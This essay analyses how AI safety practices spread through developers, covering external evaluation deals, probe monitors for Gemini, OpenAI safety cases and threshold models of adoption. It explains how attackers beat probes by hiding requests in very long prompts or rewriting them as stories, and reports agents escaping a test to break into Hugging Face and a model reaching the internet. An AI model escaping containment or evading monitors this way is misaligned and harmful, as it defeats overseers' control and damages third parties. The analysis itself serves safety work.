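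OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may speak to freely |
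| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second test of its monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Helps to monitor and debug training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

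The programme gives outsiders more information than they had before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises independent insights for both the public and OpenAI.

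The assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

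OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had also said in September that standards were lacking, so the point is fair. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why METR received much broader access at one company than at the other.

There is reason for some caution about Anthropic's record too. Reuters reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and disclosed in it that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown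 Calls* (2026) that this project began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The study therefore doesn't count as a result of the pledge, but it shows that an evaluator can be free to publish its conclusions while readers can't check most of the key evidence behind them.

Government pressure may again be part of the explanation. Later in September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but it quotes OpenAI saying only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge.

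The accord came after Altman's pledge, so signing it can't have caused the pledge, though it may well have shaped the programme that OpenAI launched two months later. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within a day, but so far it has adopted only part of the practice. If companies that signed the accord without making a pledge like Altman's give evaluators similar access, the accord probably matters more than imitation of Anthropic.

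## Communication between safety researchers and production engineers

OpenAI could match Anthropic's pledge within a day because one chief executive was answering another. A new classifier or training method usually has to pass from the researchers who devised it to the engineers who run the product, and these two groups have less in common than two chief executives do. Diffusion research offers a theory of why communication between such groups fails, though the failures may also have a simpler cause.

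### Likeness and weak ties

Rogers uses the term homophily for the degree to which two people who communicate are alike, for example in beliefs, education or social status. Heterophily is the degree to which they differ. People prefer to talk with others like themselves, and understand them more easily, because they share a vocabulary and much of their experience. But two people who know the same things about an innovation have nothing to tell each other about it. Rogers's ideal pair would therefore be alike in everything except their knowledge of the innovation. Such pairs are rare, because people who know more about an innovation also tend to have more education and higher status.

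In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explains why new information often comes from people we barely know. He defines the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, their emotional closeness, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Suppose Ana is close to both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably meet through her and get on, since close friends tend to be alike. Strong ties therefore tend to form cliques in which everyone hears the same news. Granovetter calls a tie a bridge if it is the only route between two parts of a network. If Ana's tie to Ben is strong, her other close friends will know him too and provide other routes, so a bridge is almost always a weak tie.

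Granovetter asked 54 professionals, technicians and managers near Boston, all of whom had found a new job through a contact, how often they had been seeing that person. Nine said at least twice a week, 30 said less often but more than once a year, and 15 said once a year or less. He credits Donald Light with the objection that most people have many more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might supply most job news even if each one was no more useful than a close friend. Granovetter had no data to rule this out.

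Later evidence is stronger. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) summarises a large randomised experiment on LinkedIn by Rajkumar and colleagues, which found that moderately weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong or very weak ties did. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks of very different sizes and origins.

A safety technique may be harder to pass on than news of a job vacancy. In *The search-transfer problem*, Hansen (1999) studied 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions helped project teams find useful knowledge in other divisions. These ties sped up projects when the knowledge was simple but slowed them when it was complex, because complex knowledge tended to require a strong tie to transfer. An engineer might therefore hear about a new safety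 method from an acquaintance but need much closer contact with the researchers to use it well.

### How the two groups may differ

The table lists five differences that could matter between a safety researcher and an engineer who ships models. They are inferences from the work each does, and some people do both jobs.

| | Safety researcher | Production engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | A controlled comparison on a standard test | Results on the product's own traffic |
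| Time horizon | Harms that may come from later, stronger models | The next release, or tonight's outage |
| False alarms | An error rate to weigh against missed attacks | Refused customers and alerts that wake people up |
| Latency and cost | Something to reduce once the method works | A fixed limit that every feature has to meet |
| Rewards | Publications and newly discovered failures | Launches and reliable service |

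Rogers describes laboratory schools that American colleges of education once ran to demonstrate new teaching methods. These schools had almost unlimited funds, and their classes were full of bright children of the faculty. Visiting teachers left unconvinced because their own schools were nothing like that. A production engineer may be similarly unconvinced by a result from a small research model and a carefully cleaned test set.

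### A detector that is 99 percent accurate

Suppose a safety team builds two detectors for requests that seek help with a cyberattack. It tests them on a balanced set of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. Detector A catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Detector B catches only 90 percent, but wrongly flags just 0.01 percent. (All these figures are invented.) Accuracy is the share of all requests that a detector classifies correctly, so on the balanced set

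accuracy of A = (9,900 + 9,900) / 20,000 = 99%

accuracy of B = (9,000 + 9,999) / 20,000 ≈ 95%.

The researchers recommend A. The engineer asks what it would do to a million real requests, of which perhaps 100 are harmful. For A, the answer is

attacks caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999.

About 99 percent of A's alarms in the product would be false, even though A is 99 percent accurate on the test set. The test result doesn't show this because half of the test requests are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the product.

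| Per million real requests | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 47% |
| Staff time at five minutes per alarm | 842 hours | 16 hours |

The engineer would probably choose B. If the researchers had not thought about the rarity of attacks, the table might change their minds. But they might also look at the same table and still prefer A, because it catches nine more attacks. It also raises 9,899 more false alarms, so each extra attack caught costs

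9,899 / 9 ≈ 1,100 false alarms.

Safety researchers and production engineers can agree on every measurement of a safety technique and still disagree about whether its drawbacks are acceptable. Drawbacks that are reasonable for preventing an attack on a hospital could be far too great for preventing a minor nuisance.

The engineer's question also exposes a weakness in the test. B's low error rate is based on a single false alarm among 10,000 harmless requests, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 560 false alarms per million. The safety team needs far more harmless traffic to narrow this interval, which the production team has.

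Anthropic got this kind of evidence from a shadow deployment of its constitutional classifiers. It measured a refusal rate equal to 500 per million queries in the engineer's units. If detector A takes little compute to run, it could also serve as the first stage of a similar two-stage system.

### What developers report

Some of the closest evidence on how such messages spread comes from research on security tools. In 42 one-on-one interviews, professional software developers described how they had learned about tools that find vulnerabilities in code. The interviews suggested that adoption depended on developers' social surroundings and on the channel through which they heard about a tool. Some participants trusted programmers with strong online reputations as much as they trusted their own colleagues, which makes close personal contact look less necessary than Rogers's account implies.

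In the later survey by Witschey and colleagues, the strongest predictor of use was seeing what others did with the tools, which seems to suggest that co-workers have more influence. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, argued in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that seeing a co-worker use a tool is more persuasive than an outside recommendation. The two findings are compatible if developers accept information from strangers but start using a tool only after watching somebody they know. The survey can't establish this, because many of the tool users in it were recruited from mailing lists for the tools.

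Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on models that someone else trained, a group further from the safety researchers. They interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each and surveyed 86 through the recruitment site Prolific. They also classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

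In the interviews, developers described several messages that reached them but didn't help much. One had to follow a rule against untrusted third-party libraries, but the definition was so unclear that the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Another complained that public benchmarks often didn't match the subjects that mattered to the project, an objection similar to the engineer's about the balanced test set. A third said there was no metric for deciding whether a model was safe enough, and described testing one with a few randomly selected questions.

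The survey results look like good evidence of a communication problem. Eighty-six percent of respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge made safety work harder. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest average score, at 4.26 out of 5. The trade-off between performance and safety scored lowest, at 3.72, though 64 percent still agreed it was a challenge.

There are reasons to discount this ranking. Respondents agreed with almost everything they were offered, and ten of the eleven challenges averaged between 4.00 and 4.26. People may also find it easier to blame poor documentation than to admit that they put speed first. The "knowledge gap" category was also broad. One interview comment that Gao and colleagues use to illustrate it was about ordinary users who had never heard of a privacy budget, a technical limit on how much a system may reveal about individuals.

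The respondents also differ from engineers at a frontier developer. Nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, and documentation may be many respondents' only contact with a model's makers. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can ask a colleague, so poor documentation probably matters less there, but differences in deadlines and rewards may matter just as much.

### Go-betweens, shared code and joint launches

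One remedy is to employ people who know both kinds of work. Rogers's evidence for such go-betweens comes mainly from development programmes. In India, the Allahabad Agricultural Institute found that village workers with only an elementary education reached illiterate villagers more effectively than workers with high school or university education. The workers with less schooling knew less about farming science but had more in common with the villagers.

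At an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer who has run a production service and then joins the safety team. Granovetter points out that people who change jobs create a link between their old network and their new one. Anthropic's transfer of roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work should have created many such links. Reagans and McEvily argue that people with ties to several pools of knowledge are better at explaining complex ideas to mixed audiences.

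Rogers found that field workers who linked an agency to its clients often sympathised with the clients so strongly that they tried to get around the agency's rules. A safety researcher who works with a product team every day could likewise start to excuse its shortcuts. Rogers also observed that people who communicate a lot tend to become more alike, so the researcher may gradually lose the outside view that made them useful to the team.

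Shared code reduces the amount that researchers have to explain. Hansen's results suggest that an engineer needs close contact with the researchers to absorb a complex method. If the researchers package the method as a program with sensible defaults, a casual acquaintance may be enough. This extrapolates from Hansen's study of product development in electronics, but it fits the spread of the testing framework Inspect among specialist evaluators.

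The software's default settings need as much care as its code. If the safety team sets detector A's threshold using the balanced test set, the engineer will get 9,999 false alarms per million requests, however easy the program is to install. Gao and colleagues found that 85 percent of respondents considered gaps in evaluation methods and benchmarks a challenge, and 85 percent said the same of monitoring systems. Shared software could help with both if someone adapts it to the product.

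When a researcher and an engineer jointly own a launch, both are responsible for its safety and its performance, so both have to deal with missed attacks and false alarms. Research on trust gives this arrangement some support. Levin and Cross (2004) surveyed people in three companies in different countries and found that strong ties helped transfer useful knowledge because people trusted each other's competence and goodwill. Once they controlled for trust, weak ties supplied the most useful knowledge. A joint project may therefore be valuable mostly for the trust it builds, and two people who already trust each other may gain little from working side by side.

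Developers already collaborate across departments on safety fairly often, averaging 3.09 on a four-point frequency scale in the survey by Gao and colleagues. But the survey didn't measure whether this led to safer products, and collaboration doesn't always involve understanding. One interviewee, for example, simply stopped work whenever the legal or compliance team said no.

Joint ownership also changes what people are rewarded for. If engineers adopt more safety techniques under it, they may be doing so because they now understand the researchers or because their performance reviews now depend on safety.

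### Do they misunderstand each other, or disagree?

A rival explanation is that researchers and engineers understand each other well but want different things. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, even in Rogers's own examples. In a city in Tennessee, federal rules required welfare workers to tell mothers on welfare about contraception, and almost none of the mothers adopted it. Placek, who studied the programme, mainly blamed heterophily, meaning the differences between the two groups. The workers were mostly white, middle-class graduates, while 80 percent of the mothers were Black and most had not finished high school. But the workers also sometimes raided homes at midnight to look for men, whose presence could cost a mother her benefits, so a mother could have understood the advice and still distrusted the person giving it.

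Some evidence from software is consistent with a conflict of priorities. Gao and colleagues found that 74 percent of respondents considered a lack of money and time a challenge. Respondents rated every safety concern above 4.2 out of 5 for importance, yet 12.8 percent never collected users' feedback on safety. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping, which better explanations of safety would not change.

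In the survey of security tools, bosses' expectations predicted use far better than the importance of security to the programmer's product did. NC State's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers* treats those expectations as part of corporate culture. The company's priorities may therefore matter more than the engineer's own.

OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face incident is a first-hand example from a frontier developer. The company's new rules on who must respond imply that it saw unclear responsibility as at least part of the problem. We can't tell from the rules whether the recipients understood how serious the warnings were.

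A company could begin to distinguish misunderstanding from different priorities by asking each side to state the other's case. If the engineer who rejected detector A can explain, to the researchers' satisfaction, what it would catch and why they want it, but still rejects it, misunderstanding is probably not the reason. The company could then ask both sides how many false alarms they would accept to stop one more attack. If the researchers say 2,000 and the engineer says 50, they disagree about priorities, and the calculated figure of 1,100 lies between their answers.

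An experiment would give stronger evidence. The company could randomly choose half of its product teams to receive the detector's results in the measures they already use, which are false alarms per million, added delay and running cost. In a separate random draw, it could give half of the teams extra computing power and time for safety work, so that adopting the detector would not set back their other goals. If presenting the results in the teams' own measures increases adoption, communication was part of the problem. If only the extra resources increase it, the teams probably understood the detector already and had other priorities.

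The experiment would be practical only at a large company. With the significance level and power used earlier, detecting a rise in adoption from 20 to 50 percent of teams would require about 72 teams, 36 in each half. The same 72 teams could test both changes. Translation might work only for teams with the extra resources, because engineers need to understand a technique and have the resources to use it. Reliably detecting a combined effect of that size would take roughly four times as many teams.

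## How a safety technique moves through a company

An engineer who understands a safety technique and wants to use it still can't put it into a product alone. The company has to make the technique work with the product and decide who responds to its alarms. Rogers divided this work into five stages, two before the decision to adopt, which he called initiation, and three after it, which he called implementation. He thought an organisation couldn't begin a later stage until it had settled the earlier ones, openly or by default.

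| Stage | What the organisation does | What ends the stage | How a safety technique can fail there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Recognises a problem that may need a new solution | Someone with a budget accepts that the problem is worth solving | Managers doubt that the danger is real |
| Matching | Looks for an innovation that fits the problem and thinks through how it would work | The organisation decides to adopt or reject it | It addresses a different danger, or costs too much |
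| Redefining and restructuring | Changes the innovation to suit the organisation, and the organisation to suit the innovation | A version works in the company's own conditions, and a team is responsible for it | It works in the laboratory but not in the product |
| Clarifying | Works out what the innovation means for people's jobs as more of them use it | Staff agree on what it does and what they must do | It raises an alarm and nobody knows who should act |
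| Routinising | Makes the innovation part of ordinary work | People stop thinking of it as something new | The next model ships without it |

Rogers described what happens in each stage more precisely than what ends it, so the third column is partly interpretation. The application to AI companies in the last column is not his. He also said the process can start with a solution, since organisations often notice a promising innovation and then look for a problem it could solve.

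### How a probe detects an attack

Google DeepMind's activation probes are a useful example of these stages because the company published what went wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Like the first stage of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, the simplest probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed, so it costs very little to run. These numbers, called activations, reflect what the model has worked out about the text so far. DeepMind's version uses the activations from one middle layer of the model to give each token a score, then averages the scores over all n tokens:

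probe score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Researchers train the probe's weights on prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If a new prompt's score passes a threshold, the company can intervene instead of letting the model answer.

The public record shows the first two stages only in outline. Kramár and colleagues give two reasons for wanting probes: training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough against determined attackers, and having a second, equally capable model read every conversation could double the cost. Researchers had used probes since 2016 to find out what information a network's activations contain, and Anthropic staff had tested them as cheap monitors in 2025. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, proposed the project. The record doesn't show who at Google approved it, what alternatives they rejected or when they decided to adopt it.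 The reasons Kramár and colleagues give come from a research paper written afterwards, and managers may have had others.

### What broke when prompts became long

Gemini can read prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short harmful request in a huge amount of ordinary code. In an invented example, suppose a probe flags any prompt whose average token score is above 2. Harmless tokens score 0, and each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 8. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 50 × 8 / 100 = 4, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request produces an average of 400 / 900,000, or about 0.0004, and the probe misses it.

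DeepMind's probes failed in a similar way. The averaging probe missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of long ones. The attention probe, a more advanced design that learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10 percent of short attacks and 88 percent of long ones. This is probably because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weights on a few important ones. Kramár and colleagues at one point call this fault "overtriggering", a term that normally refers to false alarms, but their results show missed attacks.

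The obvious repair is to use the highest score in the prompt instead of the average. However, a longer prompt then offers more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose the probe scores every run of ten consecutive tokens, and each harmless run has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others. A prompt of 100 tokens contains 91 such runs, and the chance of a false alarm is about 0.009 percent. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is

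1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%.

The researchers tried several compromises between the average and the maximum.

| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
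| Attention probe trained on long prompts | Weighted average | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. A company training a single probe might accept that cost. But these researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, and an automated search tried roughly 2,500 designs, so they had good reason to want a probe that could learn from short prompts alone.

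The overall error score could have hidden the problem. When the researchers set thresholds and scored the probes, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe's error score was 3.5 percent and the selected probe's was 2.6 percent. A manager who saw only those scores might not have guessed that one of the probes missed nearly nine in ten long attacks.

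The selected probe still missed 26 percent of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, and 42 percent of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. The researchers don't claim to have solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What DeepMind deployed

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is a weaker claim than saying that Google deployed the selected probe. The paper doesn't give the share of traffic the probes cover or their production threshold.

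The redefining half of the third stage is therefore well documented, but the restructuring half appears mainly in the acknowledgements. They thank a group called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to the product and name fifteen people who worked on it, none of whom is among the paper's seven authors. Google evidently did more than hand a finished probe to one engineer, but the acknowledgements don't explain how it divided responsibility.

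The public record doesn't cover the clarifying stage. Outsiders can't tell what happens after a probe raises an alarm, who handles complaints from security researchers whose legitimate requests it blocks, or whether the staff who run Gemini agree on what the probe is for.

Routinising is missing too, and probes make this stage harder than some other safeguards do. A list of forbidden words works with any model, but a probe's weights fit the activations of only one, so a new version of Gemini needs a new or at least retested probe. The practice would be routine if Google's engineers trained and checked a probe for every release. A statement in January 2026 that deployment had succeeded can't establish that they do.

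### Changing a technique, and dropping it

Rogers used "reinvention" to mean the changes adopters make to an innovation as they take it up. In *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) found good evidence that organisations were more likely to implement an innovation and make it routine if they could adapt it to local conditions. The UK Department of Health commissioned this systematic review, which covered mainly health care.

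The review also distinguishes an innovation's "hard core", which adopters can't remove without losing the innovation, from the "soft periphery" of arrangements around it. For a probe, the core is a classifier that reads activations and can lead to some action. The threshold, the second-stage check and the team on call belong to the periphery. DeepMind kept the core when it changed how a probe combines tokens. A company that ran the probe but ignored its scores would have removed the core.

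OpenAI uses similar probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models, whereas DeepMind's examine what users ask for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

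Companies also stop using techniques. Rogers distinguished replacement, in which the adopter drops an innovation for a better one, from disenchantment, in which the adopter is dissatisfied with how it performs. If Google replaced its probes with a more accurate monitor, it would be a mistake to count that as a failure of adoption. An AI company could also stop using a technique without deciding to. If a team launched a new model before anyone had trained a probe for it, the safeguard would lapse even though everyone still approved of it.

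### A technique at an earlier stage

Safety cases have not spread as far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For an AI training run, one claim in the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet. The developer would support it with a description of the isolated network and the results of attempts to break out of it. If a later attempt succeeded, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed.

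The idea of safety cases reached AI companies before OpenAI's accidents. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model when tests could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI took up the idea publicly on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, two months after the Hugging Face incident had put uncontrolled agents on its agenda. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though people sometimes summarise the post as demanding a safety case before every frontier training run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI companies could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

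OpenAI was more specific about the procedure. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally at the time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

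In Rogers's terms, OpenAI had matched a solution to its problem and begun the third stage, but it had restructured first. It had decided who could veto a safety case while it was still working out what a safety case for AI should contain.

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Seven weeks is a short time to turn an aspiration into a working practice. OpenAI may have moved quickly, or it may now use "safety case" for documents it would have called structured safety documentation in September. An outsider would need to read some completed cases, along with the dissenting reports, to tell which is true.

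DeepMind's engineers could tell that a probe had failed by counting the attacks it missed. A safety case has no comparable score, so the redefining stage ends when reviewers judge that the arguments are good enough. A record of vetoes would help, though a year without any could mean that every run was safe or that nobody was checking carefully. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, but no public source attributes the decision to a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's new process would be a large improvement if fully implemented, but that he doesn't know whether it would be enough.

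The later stages are a concern because, as Rogers warned, people may find ways around authority decisions. Greenhalgh and colleagues rate the evidence that such decisions can hinder routinising as moderate and indirect. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule (The News, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A team in that position could write a safety case just to get its run approved. The veto and the dissenting report may prevent this, but only if the people who use them have time to read the evidence.

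### The assimilation gap

*The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999), a study of business software, calls the difference between acquiring a technology and using it widely an "assimilation gap." Many firms may acquire a new technology while few put it to much use, so it can seem to have spread when researchers count purchases but may hardly have spread when they count deployments.

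In a passage quoted by the information systems scholar Swanson, Fichman and Kemerer define the assimilation gap as the difference between cumulative acquisitions and cumulative deployments across a population of potential adopters. They add that researchers can measure the gap between any two events in the assimilation process. Their population consists of firms, but the same calculation works inside one developer if each of its products counts as a potential adopter.

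Suppose a developer has 20 products and wants a classifier to screen all the traffic in each one. (The figures are again invented.)

| End of quarter | Products with the classifier installed | Products running it on all traffic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

At the end of the year, the company could truthfully say that 90 percent of its products had the classifier, but only 45 percent were fully using it, a gap of nine products. Full use was about half a year behind installation. Installations passed nine products shortly before the end of the second quarter, and full use reached nine at the end of the fourth.

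Counting products gives a small experiment the same weight as a popular chatbot. If the nine products in full use carry 95 percent of the company's traffic, the gap measured by traffic is at most 5 percent. That figure could also be misleading, because the danger may lie in the remaining 5 percent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a cybersecurity test, not from a product with millions of customers. A developer should also measure the gap separately for models with dangerous abilities or access to powerful tools.

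The list of products has to include the ones that are easy to forget, because a count of only public products would have missed the gap in Anthropic's screening of its contractors' conversations. A company could check for gaps by sending marked test requests, which the classifier should block, through every route to the model at random times. The share that gets through would be a direct estimate of the gap, so the company wouldn't have to rely on each team's own account.

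Outsiders can calculate little from OpenAI's statements about monitoring. Its August rule applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the stronger models used tools. In October, Business Today reported that OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In November, OpenAI claimed to monitor frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Monitoring has probably expanded, but the statements cover different activities, and "most" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent.

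A monitor isn't in full use either if nobody reads its alerts. The gap can be measured between any two events, so a developer could compare how many serious alerts its system raises with how many a person examines in time. OpenAI has reported that when a model reached the internet in September, its system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The median and slowest response times over several months would be more informative than one good example.

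### Do the stages explain anything?

Rogers's stages can be tested if they mean that an organisation must settle one stage before starting the next. Greenhalgh and colleagues found one large, high-quality study, by Meyer and Goes in 1988, that supports a similar sequence, from awareness, through evaluation and choice, to adoption and implementation. The rest of the evidence better fitted a messier process, in which organisations moved back and forth between starting, developing and implementing an innovation, with shocks and setbacks.

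This finding comes mostly from service organisations, where a change may involve thousands of staff and many professions. A software company might proceed in a more orderly way, but OpenAI decided who would review its safety cases before deciding what they should contain. DeepMind's probes aren't evidence either way, because research papers usually present results in a logical order, whatever order the work followed. The last stage is the least well tested. Greenhalgh and colleagues left the long-term survival of innovations out of their article because they found so little research on it.

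The stages are also weak as an explanation. In June, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert and nobody acted. Someone using Rogers's model can say that the monitoring failed at the clarifying stage, which is accurate but doesn't explain why OpenAI had left responsibility unclear when another company might not have. To explain that, we would need to know about the company's deadlines, its budget and who had the power to stop a run. The model also gives no estimate of how long a stage should take, so we can't use it to tell whether a technique is stuck or merely slow.

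A weaker version of the stage model drops the fixed order and treats the stages as five jobs that a company has to do at some point. This version fits the evidence better and still predicts that a safeguard without an owner or a place in the release process is more likely to disappear when the company replaces its AI model. The prediction could be wrong, for example if software reliably retrained every probe and no owner was needed. A developer could test it by recording at launch whether each safeguard has an owner and a place in the release process, then checking two years later which safeguards still run. Without such results, the stages are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a safeguard than as an explanation of why it lasted or failed.

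## Techniques that work only if most developers adopt them

A developer can install a safeguard in every product, put someone in charge of it and keep it running, and still gain little if its rivals don't do the same. Watermarking one company's images is of limited use to viewers if other companies' image generators don't add watermarks. A company that slows its training alone may lose its lead. In Bass's model, each new adopter makes the next adoption slightly more likely, but a company may not adopt techniques like these at all until enough others have.

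### Thresholds and critical mass

A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) places it at the point where, in that person's view, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. A group's critical mass is the number of adopters beyond which further adoption sustains itself.

Suppose six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where a developer's threshold is the number of others that must adopt a technique before it does. The developer with a threshold of 0 adopts first, which leads the developer with a threshold of 1 to adopt, and so on until all six have adopted. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first developer would adopt, because each of the other five would be waiting for at least two adopters.

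In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, breaking a window. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Low adoption of a safety technique is therefore weak evidence that most developers don't want it.

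For larger groups, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has already joined, the share that will have joined at the next step is F(r), and the process stops where

F(r) = r.

Granovetter considered crowds of 100 people whose thresholds, the number of others who must join before each person will, follow a bell curve with an average of 25. In his model, about four people end up joining if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13, because a wider spread includes more people willing to go early. Both crowds have the same average threshold, so a survey reporting only developers' average willingness to adopt would miss the difference.

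### Deriving a threshold from payoffs

A company's threshold depends on what it gains and loses. Let N be the number of developers and n the number of others that have adopted. A simple formula for what a developer gains by adopting, compared with abstaining, is

gain = b + sn − k − d(N − 1 − n),

where

- b is the private benefit, which the developer gets even if it adopts alone
- s is the shared benefit that each other adopter adds, and that only adopters receive
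- k is the direct cost
- d is what the developer loses to each rival that abstains.

Take six developers, with b = 1, s = 0.5, k = 2 and d = 0.4. (The numbers are invented and the units don't matter.) The gain is then

1 + 0.5n − 2 − 0.4(5 − n) = 0.9n − 3.

| Others that have adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adopting | −3.0 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

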